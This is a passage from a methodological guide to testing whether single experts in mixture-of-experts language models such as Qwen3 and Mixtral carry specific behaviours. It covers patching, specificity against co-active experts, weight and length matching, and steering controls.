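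The recurrence rule in the second stage prevents an expert that was active on only one or two prompts from being chosen because its average was extreme by chance. An average over two prompts has eight times the standard error of an average over 128. The rule also limits the number of candidates. With top-8 routing, the router makes 8 × 128 = 1,024 selections at that layer and position across the discovery cases. Each expert that meets the rule accounts for at least 64 of these selections, so at most 1,024 / 64 = 16 experts can meet it. With top-2 routing, there are 256 selections, so at most 4 experts can meet the rule.

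The actual limits were a little lower. L44E069 accounted for 112 of the 1,024 selections, leaving 912, enough for 14 other experts. In Mixtral, L19E006 accounted for 91 of 256, leaving enough for two others. The expert stage therefore searched at most 15 candidates in the first model and 3 in Mixtral, instead of 128 and 8.

In the Qwen3 data, the rule excludes any expert that the router uses for only one type of fact. The most frequent type, the country in which something lies, supplies only 21 of the 256 cases, so such an expert could never reach 64 discovery cases. A researcher who expects to find one should run the whole search on prompts of a single type, still requiring the expert to be active in half of them.

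### Choosing a candidate by its routing

Another way to avoid the bias is to choose the candidate without looking at any measured effects, so that chance errors in them can't influence the choice. Salomone and colleagues used routing records to fix their six groups before removing any experts. At each layer, Athmaram and colleagues chose the expert that the router most often ranked first for a concept's own words.

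Routing statistics may point to the wrong expert. Engmann and colleagues ranked the active experts by a routing statistic at each of 200 token positions per layer, then compared the change in loss from removing the highest-ranked expert with the change from removing the lowest-ranked one. Removing the highest-ranked expert did not reliably increase loss more in any of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. When Athmaram and colleagues removed their religion expert on 64 held-out prompts, the probability of religious words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than when they removed a matched expert. The interval ran from a 0.62-point larger fall to a 0.04-point smaller one.

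Routing statistics take little compute, since one pass over the prompts gives them for every expert. But an experimenter with enough compute to run interventions on a discovery set will probably find better candidates that way, provided the test uses other prompts.

### Specificity

Specificity is the candidate's rescue minus the mean rescue of its co-active experts on the same prompts. In the invented example, expert A's co-active experts B, C and D have a mean rescue of (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.12, so A's specificity is 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48.

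The choice of comparison experts matters a great deal. Suppose that the layer in the example has 64 experts in all and that the router selects the same four in the clean and the corrupted run. Patching any of the other 60 then rescues nothing. The table compares each active expert with a random other expert of the layer and with its co-active experts:

| Expert | Rescue | Lead over a random expert of the layer | Specificity |
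| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.19 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.24 |

All four experts have a larger effect than a random expert, even D, whose effect is the smallest. Only A has a larger effect than its co-active experts. The third column nearly matches the second because the random expert's rescue is nearly always zero, so comparing with a random expert adds almost nothing to a test of whether the effect differs from zero.

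The specificities add up to zero, apart from rounding, and this is no accident. If k experts are active, the candidate's rescue is r and the rescues of all k add up to S, then

specificity = r − (S − r) / (k − 1) = k / (k − 1) · (r − S / k)

Specificity is the candidate's lead over the average active expert, multiplied by a constant. These leads sum to zero across the active experts, so whenever the experts differ, at least one has positive specificity, and a search will find it. A positive value on the discovery prompts is therefore almost guaranteed, so it is not evidence. Positive specificity is evidence only when the experimenter fixes the expert first and then measures specificity on fresh prompts.

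Each candidate has one co-active expert in Mixtral and seven in Qwen3. For Qwen3, Lu and colleagues' main analysis compared the candidate with three of the seven, drawn at random for each prompt. They also report a version that averages over all seven, which gives the expected result of drawing one at random, without the noise of the draw. For 128 prompts, this takes up to 896 patched runs instead of 384, a modest increase in compute that removes a random choice critics could question.

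### Why random experts are too easy an opponent

Removing an expert that the router did not select changes nothing at that token. Where the model normalises over the selected experts, even the score of such an expert has no influence on the layer's output, as *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) points out. Averaged over the experts in a layer, the share of tokens on which an expert is active is exactly k divided by the number of experts, however unevenly the router spreads its choices:

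| Model | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Chance that a random expert is active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak's model | 1,024 | 12 | 1.2% |

The last row explains why Ternovtsii and Bilak measured a 0.0 percent effect for random experts but a 33.7 percent fall in the probability of time words for their "temporal" expert. One version of their model picks 12 of 1,024 experts at once, and another picks four in each of three rounds, so it also uses at most 12. Their companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), also describes the model as top-12 with 1,024 experts.

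Even if every expert in the layer mattered as much as the temporal one whenever it was active, suppressing a random expert would lower the probability of time words by only about 0.4 percent on average (1.2 percent of 33.7 percent). The comparison would therefore have come out almost the same whether or not the temporal expert is special.

Ternovtsii and Bilak also suppressed four experts that they had labelled by the words each one promotes. Suppressing the geographic expert lowered the probability of its words by 23.2 percent. Suppressing the expert for connectives such as "moreover" lowered the probability of its words by only 0.4 percent, and suppressing the one for cardinal numbers had no measurable effect. They attribute these last two results to the router rarely selecting those experts on the test prompts. Inactivity could therefore explain why suppressing a random expert has no effect,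 just as it could for a carefully chosen one.

A fair test would suppress, one at a time, the other experts that the router selected alongside the temporal expert on the same prompts. If each of them lowered the probability of time words by a few percent, the temporal expert's effect would be unusual. If several lowered it by 30 percent, there would be little reason to single out that expert as temporal.

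Experiments that remove experts throughout a text face a milder version of the problem, since a random expert will be active on some tokens. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, removing about 20 chosen experts per question turned 48.0 percent of GLM-4.5-Air's right answers wrong, compared with 5.0 percent when equally many random experts were removed. But that model selects 8 of 128 experts per layer, so only one or two experts in a random set of 20 are active at any token. The chosen experts were those the router gave more weight when the model answered the same question correctly, so they were presumably active much more often.

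The paper's second baseline removes the experts that the method found for a different question, which turned 7.3 percent of the right answers wrong. This is useful evidence that the chosen experts are not simply important for all questions, but the experts it removes need not be active on the tested question either. Some of the gap between 48 and 5 percent would probably remain against a stricter baseline, but we can't tell how much without removing other experts that were active equally often on the same question.

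Random groups are a tougher comparison when they are large. The random groups of 16 that Salomone and colleagues removed from Command A+ contain, on average, one of the eight experts active at each layer and token. Removing these groups raised loss on Arabic text by up to 0.64 nats, compared with 1.80 for the Arabic group. The comparison still favours the Arabic group, because its members were chosen for being unusually active on Arabic.

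### The two candidates on fresh prompts

Lu and colleagues report these averages over all 128 validation cases in each model, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| | Qwen3, L44E069 | Mixtral, L19E006 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue by the whole layer | 0.901 (0.752 to 1.053) | 0.457 (0.331 to 0.579) |
| Rescue by the expert | 0.463 (0.344 to 0.590) | 0.099 (0.018 to 0.175) |
| Specificity | 0.400 (0.276 to 0.533) | −0.175 (−0.284 to −0.072) |

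Both experts pass a test against zero, so with that test alone an experimenter could have reported a factual-recall expert in each model, chosen on one set of prompts and confirmed on another. Only L44E069, however, rescues more than its co-active neighbours, and by a wide margin. L19E006, the Mixtral candidate, rescues 0.099, while its comparison experts average 0.099 + 0.175 = 0.274, nearly three times as much.

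Fresh prompts alone could not have revealed this, because they correct the estimate of L19E006's effect and the corrected estimate is still positive. In Mixtral, almost any active expert in layer 19 would have shown a positive effect, because the layer as a whole helps and its output is the sum of only two experts' contributions. Together, the two experts restore about as much as the whole layer.

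Compared with all co-active experts in Qwen3, L44E069 has a lead of 0.441 (0.309 to 0.584) across the 115 cases where a full comparison was possible. Counting the other 13 cases as zero would reduce the lead to 0.396 across all 128, so drawing three comparison experts instead of using them all made little difference. L44E069 also keeps a lead over the co-active expert closest to it in routing weight, and a smaller lead when both patch vectors have the same length.

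This is good evidence that L44E069 has an advantage over other active experts, but the advantage concerns a small part of the behaviour. The noise removed 5.7 logits on average. The clean output of layer 44 restored 0.9 of them, and L44E069 restored about 0.46, or 8 percent of the logits removed.

### Rank

Specificity compares the candidate with the average co-active expert, but it doesn't show how often the candidate beats all of them. Suppose the candidate rescues 2.0 logits on one prompt and 0.1 on each of three others, while every co-active expert rescues 0.2 on all four. The candidate's mean is 0.575, so its specificity is 0.375, but it ranks first on only one prompt and last on the other three.

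L44E069 ranks first among the active experts in 53 of the 115 cases and in the top two in 74. Its mean rank is 2.90. An expert with no advantage over its seven co-active experts would have a mean rank of about 4.5 and would come first in about 14 cases. So a few extreme prompts cannot fully explain the candidate's advantage in the average.

In 62 of the 115 cases, however, at least one other active expert rescued as much or more, so L44E069 can't be described as the expert that factual recall in layer 44 usually depends on most. It is the strongest on average, and it was the strongest in the other 53 cases. This is a hard standard, because the best of the seven rivals is picked after the results for each prompt are known, and so benefits from luck in the same way as the winner of a search. A rival that came second overall might rank first on very few prompts.

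An experimenter should report both specificity and rank, and say beforehand which one the claim depends on. Specificity is required to claim that an expert is more important than a typical active expert. To claim that it is the most important active expert, the experimenter needs a high share of first places, or at least a direct comparison with the strongest rival. That rival must also be chosen on the discovery prompts.

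### Prompts on which the candidate is inactive

L44E069 was inactive in the clean run in only 12 of the 128 validation cases, but L19E006 was inactive in 45. Lu and colleagues include these cases when calculating both rescue and specificity. An inactive candidate usually rescues nothing, while the experts that the router selected may well rescue something, so the case lowers the candidate's specificity even though the candidate took no part in it.

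This accounts for most of the Mixtral result. L19E006's specificity was −0.175 over all 128 cases, but −0.081 in the 83 cases where it was active. The other 45 cases must therefore average about −0.35, and they contribute some 70 percent of the total deficit. When both experts are active, L19E006 trails its partner only slightly. It shows no advantage in either set of cases, so the claim that it is a special expert fails, but the evidence that it is worse than its partner is much weaker than −0.175 suggests.

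For claims about the behaviour, the average over all cases is the better primary measure of specificity, as it is of rescue. A report should also give the average over active cases and the number of cases in each average.

Dropping cases is safe only if the rule for dropping them depends on something the patch could not affect, such as routing in the clean run. Leaving out every case with no rescue as uninformative would violate this condition. For L44E069, it would remove 26 cases and raise the average from 0.463 to 0.58, simply because it removes some failures and no successes.

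### Would another split have given another expert?

The choice of expert could depend on how the cases were divided into discovery and validation sets. Lu and colleagues therefore repeated the selection for Qwen3 with five random splits of the 256 cases and five recurrence thresholds, from 32 to 96 discovery cases. The loosest threshold allows up to 32 candidates and the strictest up to 10. The procedure selected L44E069 in all 25 settings. Its average specificity on the validation halves was 0.344, compared with 0.400 in the original split, so the original split probably overstated the expert's specificity slightly.

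The check shows that the choice of expert does not depend on one split or one threshold. Its 25 settings are not 25 replications, because they all draw on the same 256 cases and use only five validation halves, which overlap. Changing the threshold without changing the selected expert does not change the validation result.

Prompts about the same type of fact can also be so similar that a random split puts near-copies on both sides. The measured specificity of L44E069 varies with the type, from −0.17 for an athlete's position to 1.35 for a person's place of work, although these figures rest on six and five cases. To avoid this overlap, Lu and colleagues divided the types of fact into five groups, each time choosing the expert on four groups and testing it on the fifth. They selected L44E069 all five times, and its specificity on the held-out types was 0.388 (0.297 to 0.484). Layer 44 was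 fixed throughout, so this procedure does not test the choice of layer.

They also varied the strength of the noise while keeping the expert fixed. Rescue was 0.098 logits at a third of the usual strength and 0.478 at four thirds. The loss caused by the noise grew almost proportionally, from 1.3 to 6.0 logits, so L44E069 restored about 8 percent of it at every setting. A rescue in logits is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports how large a loss the noise caused.

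The most convincing check used new facts. With looser filters, Lu and colleagues collected 512 cases per model and repeated the whole procedure, including the layer sweep. In both models, it selected the same layer and expert as before. Only 15 of the 256 new validation cases had been among the original 256. Without those 15, the specificity of L44E069 was 0.380 (0.259 to 0.509).

For L19E006 it was −0.128 (−0.280 to 0.014), and its rescue was 0.123 (−0.010 to 0.250). Both intervals include zero, so the Mixtral expert no longer clearly passes even the test against zero.

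This larger run also gives a rough idea of how much the search inflated the measured effects. L44E069 rescued 0.454 logits on the new discovery cases and 0.400 on the validation cases, while L19E006 rescued 0.114 and 0.119. Chance could produce either difference. Because few experts were eligible and Qwen3 had a clear leader, luck could have had little influence on which expert was chosen. It could have had far more in a search over all 6,144 experts without a recurrence rule.

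Most of the other controls on L44E069 are less independent than this. The weight-matched comparison, the comparison with all co-active experts and a test with patch vectors from the wrong facts all use the original 128 validation cases. If L44E069 happens to have a larger effect on those cases than on other prompts, all of these controls will be skewed in its favour, so several favourable results on them are weaker evidence than the same results on separate prompts. Reusing the cases does not bring back the bias of the search, however, because Lu and colleagues never used them to choose a new layer or expert.

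Reuse does more harm when an experimenter sees the first validation result and then decides which control to run, or which version of it to report, because the prompts are no longer fresh for that decision. An experimenter with enough prompts can set aside a third group at the start and not use it until the list of controls is final. CounterFact had ample records for this, since the original Qwen3 search used only 390 of its 21,919.

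## Matching on routing weight and on size of contribution

In the invented example, expert A rescues 0.48 logits more than the average co-active expert. But A also has a larger routing weight (0.40 versus 0.20) and a longer patch vector (6 versus 2). Its greater effect could come from what it computes, or just from making a larger change to the hidden state. An experimenter can test this by comparing A with a co-active expert of similar routing weight, then repeating the comparison with both patch vectors scaled to the same length.

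### How weight and size are related

A contribution is an expert's output times its routing weight, so its length is

‖g_e(h) · E_e(h)‖ = g_e(h) · ‖E_e(h)‖

Matching on weight therefore does not match size, and matching on size does not match weight.

Engmann and colleagues measured how closely routing weight tracks size of contribution in Qwen1.5-MoE. In each of five layers, they compared the routing weights of the 60 routed experts with their displacements. An expert's displacement is the distance the layer's output moves when that expert is removed, which equals its contribution norm if routing is held fixed. The rank correlation was between 0.56 and 0.74 across the five layers. Some correlation is automatic, because routing weight is one of the two factors multiplied to give the contribution norm. An expert matched on weight will therefore tend to be closer in contribution size as well,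 but often not close enough.

Pruning methods, which delete experts to save memory, use the same product. *REAP the Experts* (2025) scores each expert by its weighted output length, averaged over the tokens on which it is active. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, show that the product is only part of the disturbance if the router picks a replacement. The rest, which they call the rerouting residual, comes from the replacement and the new weights of the remaining experts.

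Ignoring the residual makes little difference to pruning. Liu and colleagues ranked experts with and without it, and the sets they would delete overlapped by about 95 percent in most cases and by more than 85 percent in the worst. But these rankings average over about half a million tokens, and the residual could still be large on a single token. An experimenter who masks experts should therefore measure the whole change in the layer's output and match on that.

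In patching, size also depends on the corrupted run. If an expert has the same weight g in both runs, the length of its patch vector is

‖δ_e‖ = g · ‖E_e(clean) − E_e(corrupted)‖

An expert with a long output that the noise barely changes will have a short patch vector. In the example, dividing patch norm by weight gives 15 for A and 8.6 for B. A's patch vector is twice as long as B's mainly because A's output changes 1.75 times as much between the runs. A's higher weight adds only a factor of 1.14. A patch vector can also be long because the router dropped the expert in the corrupted run, so there is no output from that run to subtract.

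### Nearest routing weight

For each prompt, the experimenter looks at the experts that are co-active with the candidate c in the clean run and picks the one with the nearest weight:

m = the co-active expert e with the smallest |g_e(clean) − g_c(clean)|

weight-matched specificity = rescue(c) − rescue(m)

For A, the match is B, with a weight of 0.35 against 0.40. The weight-matched specificity is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

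This rule always returns an expert, even when none is close. If the four weights were 0.70, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, the rule would match the first expert to one with about a sixth of its weight. The experimenter should therefore set a maximum gap, which statisticians call a caliper, before looking at the validation results. A reasonable choice is to accept a match only if its weight is within 20 percent of the candidate's, which for A means between 0.32 and 0.48.

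This comparison excludes prompts on which the candidate expert has no acceptable match. The exclusion doesn't introduce the kind of bias described for zero-rescue cases, because it depends only on the routing in the clean run. But it limits the claim to prompts with a match, so the report should include the number of excluded prompts.

### Scaling both vectors to the shorter length

The second procedure shortens the longer of the two patch vectors:

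L = the smaller of ‖δ_c‖ and ‖δ_m‖

scaled δ_e = δ_e · L / ‖δ_e‖, for e = c and e = m

The experimenter then patches in each scaled vector separately and subtracts B's rescue from A's, as before. Scaling halves A's vector from length 6 to 3 and leaves B's at 3. If rescue is proportional to length, A's rescue is now 0.30 and its advantage over B is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

The results of the three comparisons fit in one table, with A's value first in each pair:

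| A compared with | Routing weight | Patch norm | Rescue | A's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the average co-active expert | 0.40, 0.20 | 6, 2 | 0.60, 0.12 | 0.48 |
| B, the nearest in weight | 0.40, 0.35 | 6, 3 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B, at equal length | 0.40, 0.35 | 3, 3 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.10 |

Halving A's vector to match the length of B's removes three quarters of A's advantage. Doubling B's vector instead removes only half, leaving a difference of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The share varies because rescue is the product of length and rescue per unit of length, and there is no unique way to divide a difference between two products into a part for each factor. At equal length, A rescues 1.5 times as much as B whichever vector the experimenter scales, so this ratio is worth reporting alongside the difference.

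Shortening A's patch vector is still a better default than lengthening B's. When A is active in both runs, adding half its patch vector puts its contribution midway between the corrupted and clean values. Doubling B's vector pushes B's contribution well past its clean value, perhaps to one the model never produces on its own.

### How much of L44E069's advantage survives

Lu and colleagues applied both procedures to L44E069, their Qwen3 candidate, on the 116 validation cases in which it was active in the clean run:

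| | Original length | Equal length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue by L44E069 | 0.513 (0.383 to 0.651) | 0.239 (0.177 to 0.302) |
| Rescue by the weight-matched expert | 0.054 (0.017 to 0.091) | 0.051 (0.016 to 0.086) |
| Specificity | 0.459 (0.322 to 0.607) | 0.188 (0.119 to 0.259) |

About 41 percent of L44E069's advantage over the weight-matched expert remains when their patch vectors have equal length (0.188 out of 0.459). The matched expert's rescue hardly changed, so its vector was probably the shorter one in most cases. L44E069's rescue fell by more than half. If rescue is roughly proportional to vector length, L44E069's vector was typically about twice as long as the matched expert's.

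Lu and colleagues conclude that routing weight and patch norm "do not explain the advantage". This is correct if it means they do not explain all of it, since the interval for the equal-length comparison lies well above zero. But more than half of the advantage disappeared when the vectors had the same length, so it would be wrong to conclude that size is irrelevant.

The ratio is more favourable to the expert. L44E069 rescued about 9.5 times as much as its match at the original lengths and 4.7 times as much at equal length. If rescue is proportional to vector length, lengthening the match's vector instead of shortening L44E069's would have raised the match's rescue to roughly 0.12 and left almost 90 percent of L44E069's advantage. Lu and colleagues did not test this. Their results support the claim that L44E069 has a longer patch vector than an expert of similar weight and also rescues more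 per unit of length.

Lu and colleagues set no maximum gap between matched weights and do not report the gaps, so it is unknown how similar the weights were. Athmaram and colleagues found that the router's top-ranked expert in Qwen3 has a weight of about 0.42, which leaves 0.58 for the other seven. If L44E069 usually has such a weight, the expert with the next-highest weight could have anything from about 0.08, if the seven are equal, to 0.42. An expert with a weight of 0.08 would be a poor control for weight.

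The weight-matched expert also rescued no more than the average co-active expert, whose rescue was roughly 0.07. Weight may have little influence on rescue in this layer, or L44E069 may have had a far higher weight than the other co-active experts, so that even the closest match had an ordinary weight. A poor weight match affects the equal-length result less, because under fixed routing weight changes the layer's output only by changing a contribution's length, and scaling the vectors removes that difference.

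A balance table would settle the question. It shows how similar the candidate and its matches were on everything other than the outcome, and for a patching experiment it should include:

- routing weight in the clean and the corrupted run;
- patch norm, and the length of the raw output;
- the share of prompts on which each expert was still active in the corrupted run;
- the average and the largest absolute gap in weight.

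The absolute gap matters because two experts can have the same average weight and still be poorly matched on every prompt. This happens if the match is 0.10 heavier than the candidate on half the prompts and 0.10 lighter on the other half.

### Models with two active experts

When the router selects only two experts, the candidate has one co-active expert, so the experimenter cannot choose another with a closer weight. In Mixtral, the two weights sum to 1, so a candidate with a weight of 0.60 always has a partner at 0.40. Under the 20 percent rule, the partner is an acceptable match only when the candidate's weight is between about 0.45 and 0.56. An experimenter could restrict the comparison to prompts in that range, but would have to discard many others.

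Lu and colleagues instead scaled both vectors to the shorter length in the 83 cases where L19E006, their Mixtral candidate, was active. The candidate rescued 0.046 and its partner 0.108, giving a specificity of −0.062, compared with −0.081 at the original lengths. The candidate still did worse than its partner at equal length, so a shorter vector does not explain why it rescued less.

### The objection to equal lengths

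Training shapes the length of an expert's output as well as its direction. Suppose expert A recalls locations by writing a vector long enough to outweigh everything else in the layer. Halving that vector to match a control produces an output A never writes, and testing it may hide the property that makes A effective. In causal inference, this mistake is called adjusting for a mediator, a quantity through which the cause acts. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same blood pressure will make the drug look useless.

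On the other hand, a comparison at the original lengths cannot distinguish an expert that handles locations specifically from one that writes a long vector on every prompt. The three early experts in Qwen3 that produce enormous hidden-state values would show a larger effect than almost any neighbour. Checking the length of A's contribution on other prompts helps separate the two cases. If it is long only when the prompt concerns a location, its length is plausibly part of how A handles locations. If it is equally long on recipes and computer code, scaling the contributions to equal length is the fairer test.

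The case for controlling weight is stronger, because the router sets the weight, while the expert produces the output. An experimenter can equalise the weights alone by multiplying B's patch vector by 0.40/0.35. If rescue scales in proportion to the patch, B then rescues 0.23 and A's advantage is 0.37. A keeps any advantage that comes from the length of its own output vector.

Even routing weight may be part of the behaviour. Liu and colleagues ranked experts for pruning separately on web text, code and mathematics. The three lists of lowest-ranked experts agreed less when the score included routing weights, which suggests that the weights reflect the kind of text. If the router gives A a high weight mainly on location prompts, that weight is part of how the model uses A for locations, and matching on it excludes that part from the comparison.

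So neither version is simply the correct one, and the choice depends on the claim:

| Comparison | What a clear advantage for A would show |
| --- | --- |
| All co-active experts, original lengths | A's contribution, as the model uses it, restores more than a typical active expert's |
| Nearest in weight, original lengths | A's contribution restores more than that of an expert with about the same routing weight |
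| Nearest in weight, equal lengths | The direction of A's patch vector is more useful than the direction of its match's |
| Random vector of equal length | A's effect is not just the result of a push of that size |

The weight-matched comparison at the original lengths is the natural primary test of whether an expert has more effect than comparable experts. The equal-length version should appear next to it. If A has the larger effect in the first comparison but not in the second, the experimenter can still report that A has the larger effect, but should add that this is due to the size of its contribution. To claim that A encodes something its neighbours don't, the experimenter needs the equal-length result.

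### Responses that are not proportional

The 0.10 in the worked example assumes that half of A's patch vector rescues half as much. Later layers need not respond like that, and the conclusion can change with the shape of the response. A rescues 0.60 at full length in every row below:

| Response to A's patch vector | Rescue at half length | A's advantage over B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| proportional | 0.30 | 0.10 |
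| levels off early | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| weak until the vector is long | 0.10 | −0.10 |

In the last row, A appears worse than B at equal length, although it restores three times as much in the actual model. Patching each expert at a quarter, half, three quarters and the whole of its length shows how its effect changes with length. This takes six more runs per prompt and shows whether the ranking of the two experts depends on the length at which they are compared.

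Much larger changes of scale occur in activation steering, where researchers add a vector to the hidden state to change what a model does. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. They gave a Qwen and a Llama model prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers, then added the function vector to restore the task. For comparison, they copied the final-token hidden state from a correct prompt into the chosen layer and every later one. The function vector had 54 percent of the effect of this copying in Qwen and 82 percent in Llama.

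The effective vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical difference between the hidden states on the correct and the shuffled prompts. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to that typical length, the effects fell to 0.7 percent in Qwen and 1.7 percent in Llama. If the effects were proportional to vector length, they would have fallen to about 0.7 and 3.2 percent. Qwen's result matches that prediction and only Llama's looks clearly weaker, so the sharp fall is not in itself evidence of a threshold.

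The experiment is better evidence for caution about scaling vectors up. A vector dozens of times longer than the model's own changes can control the answer even when a vector of natural size in the same direction does almost nothing. A patch from a clean run already has a natural length, so an experimenter who lengthens it should report by how much and should not treat the result as a measure of what the expert normally does.

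### Forcing experts in at chosen weights

Another approach is to set the weight directly. In their main experiments, Athmaram and colleagues added a bias of 8 to an expert's router score, which gave the expert a weight of about 0.96 in Qwen3, more than twice the usual weight of a top-ranked expert. The weight clearly affected the outcome, because raising the bias from 6 to 8 increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457 without changing the ranking. The experts associated with clock times already ranked first in every steered layer at a bias of 6.

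In their weight experiment with the religion experts, 0.125 and 0.42 were only nominal weights. Athmaram and colleagues set them before the model rescaled the selected weights to sum to 1, so the weight that the expert actually received, the delivered weight, was higher:

| Nominal weight | Delivered weight | Probability of religious words, relative to normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.125 | 0.27 | 0.95 (0.49 to 1.81) |
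| 0.42 | 0.55 | 3.45 (1.44 to 9.82) |

In both rows, the other selected experts must have kept a combined weight of about 0.34, since 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.34) is 0.55 and 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.34) is 0.27. A nominal weight of about 0.25 would have delivered the natural 0.42. The threefold rise therefore occurred at a delivered weight (0.55) about 30 percent above that of a typical top-ranked expert, and the null result occurred at about twice an equal share among eight experts (0.27). The effect at a delivered weight of 0.42 is probably between the two. Athmaram and colleagues acknowledge that the religion experts and the random experts did not receive exactly the same weight either.

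The delivered weight doubled between the two rows, while the effect went from nothing to more than threefold. This also suggests that one cannot infer the effect at one weight from the effect at another. The effect may rise steeply with weight, or the forced expert may have to make up for the loss of the expert it displaced before it can raise the probability.

Random experts are a weak comparison if they differ from the religion experts in how often they are active or how large their outputs are (the norm). Athmaram and colleagues matched random experts to the religion experts on each property separately. At full steering strength, the religion experts made religious words 3.7 times as likely as frequency-matched experts did, and 6.6 times as likely as norm-matched experts did. On a second list of religious words, not used to build the path, the ratios were 7.4 and 1.5 respectively.

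All four ratios favour the religion experts, so neither frequency nor output length fully accounts for their effect. The size of the advantage is uncertain because it falls from 6.6 to 1.5 when only the word list changes. These comparisons also use the unnaturally high weight of the main experiments. Like the weight experiment, they steer a whole path, so a separate test would be needed to show an effect of this size for any single expert.

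Close matches can be hard to find. When Athmaram and colleagues removed a single naturally selected religion expert, their norm-matched comparison covered only 42 of the 64 prompts. An experimenter who plans to match should therefore start with more prompts than the final comparison needs.

### Random directions of the same length

A random vector of equal length is an easy control to build, and steering studies often use one. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, looked for directions that make a model switch language. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, adding the English-to-Chinese direction produced text with 99.4 percent Chinese characters, compared with 2.7 percent for random vectors of the same length. In the late layers of a smaller Llama model, random vectors also caused some drift between languages, so this control can be a stricter test in some models than in others.

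This comparison rules out the possibility that any change of that size makes the model write Chinese. It rules out little else, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction. With 2,048 dimensions, as in Srivastav's models, the typical cosine between a random vector and a chosen direction is about 0.02. Almost all of the random vector's length lies in directions that may not affect the behaviour.

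Shih and colleagues show how much the choice matters. They scaled several other vectors to the length of the function vector. Three were structured, meaning that they came from the model's own activity: the difference between the hidden states on the correct and the shuffled version of the same prompt, the average of this difference over other prompts, and the function vector of a different task. The fourth was random. Effects are shares of the reference effect:

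| | Function vector for the task | Structured comparison vectors | Random vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 0.544 | 0.612 to 0.665 | 0.175 |
| Llama | 0.824 | −0.316 to 0.085 (range includes the random vector) | |

In Qwen, every other structured vector did at least as well as the function vector, so the effect was not specific to that vector. Comparing it only with a random vector would have hidden this, because the function vector's effect was three times as strong as the random one's. Two of the structured vectors come from the same task and were likely to work, so the more informative comparison is with the function vector of a different task, whose effect was at least 0.612. In Llama, none of the other vectors came close, and the effect was specific to the task's own vector.

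A structured control for expert A is the patch vector of a co-active expert B, scaled to the same length as A's. B's vector is the output of a trained component on the same token, so later layers are likely to respond to it in some way. If A's vector has a larger effect than a random vector but not than B's, A's direction is useful in the way that many experts' directions are. The random vector is still a useful check, as long as it isn't the only control.

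Equal length also does not guarantee an equal disturbance. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, point out that a model's output may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. They therefore match steering vectors on how much each one shifts the next-token probabilities on neutral prompts. They measure the shift by KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For a small push of size c in direction v, the divergence is approximately

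κ ≈ ½ c² · vᵀFv

where the matrix F records how sensitive the output is to a small push in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one vector as for another of the same length, the first causes four times the divergence, and the experimenter has to halve it to make the two equal.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used this kind of matching together with two simpler controls. Its steering vectors came from the average difference between hidden states for answers that do and do not show a behaviour, such as flattering the user. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, they shifted the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. Random vectors of equal length, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random vectors matched on KL divergence all had average effects near zero, so size is unlikely to explain the steering effect. None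 of these controls used the vector for another behaviour, the kind of control that exposed the lack of specificity in Qwen.

KL matching is harder to apply to a single expert because the expert's patch vector differs from prompt to prompt. One could average A's and B's patch vectors over the discovery prompts, add each average to the same layer on unrelated text, and find the scale at which they disturb the output equally. None of the single-expert studies described here does this. The method would be most useful when A and B have similar patch norms but removing A disturbs unrelated text much more than removing B does.

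The random-expert control in Ternovtsii and Bilak was far from matched on this measure. Suppressing the temporal expert produced a KL divergence of 0.139 on the prompts for time words, compared with 0.000 for a random expert.

### Why the match should come from the same layer

Experts from other layers make poor controls, even when no co-active expert in the candidate's layer matches it, because the size of an expert's contribution changes too much with depth. In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues found that removing one expert displaces the layer's output by an average of 0.0041 in the first layer and 0.1697 in the last, a 41-fold increase. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the displacement grew about 38-fold. Scaling a last-layer expert's output to the length of a first-layer expert's would leave about 2 percent of its contribution.

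The effect on the model's predictions does not grow at the same rate as the length of the expert's contribution. Removing the highest-weight expert raised the loss by 0.009 nats in OLMoE's first layer and by 0.082 in its last, roughly a 9-fold increase. Contributions of the same length therefore affect predictions by different amounts at different depths.

Part of the reason is that the hidden state itself changes in size from layer to layer. Raj therefore measures the strength of an intervention as a fraction of the typical length of the hidden state at that layer:

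η = ‖added vector‖ / average length of the hidden state

Using the same relative size, η, at every layer makes interventions comparable in size but not in effect. Raj steered one behaviour and measured another at seven depths, with η fixed at 0.20. At 42 percent of the way through the model, the average change was about 0.036, at least twice the change at any of the other six depths, where it ranged from 0.006 to 0.016.

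Candidates in different layers each need their own co-active comparison. To judge which candidate matters more, the experimenter can then compare their rescues in logits, or as shares of their own layers' rescues, without scaling any vector across layers.

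## Testing whether the effect belongs to the claimed behaviour

Every comparison so far has tested specificity by varying the expert while keeping the behaviour fixed. To test selectivity, the experimenter keeps expert A fixed and checks whether it contributes more to locations than to dates or arithmetic.

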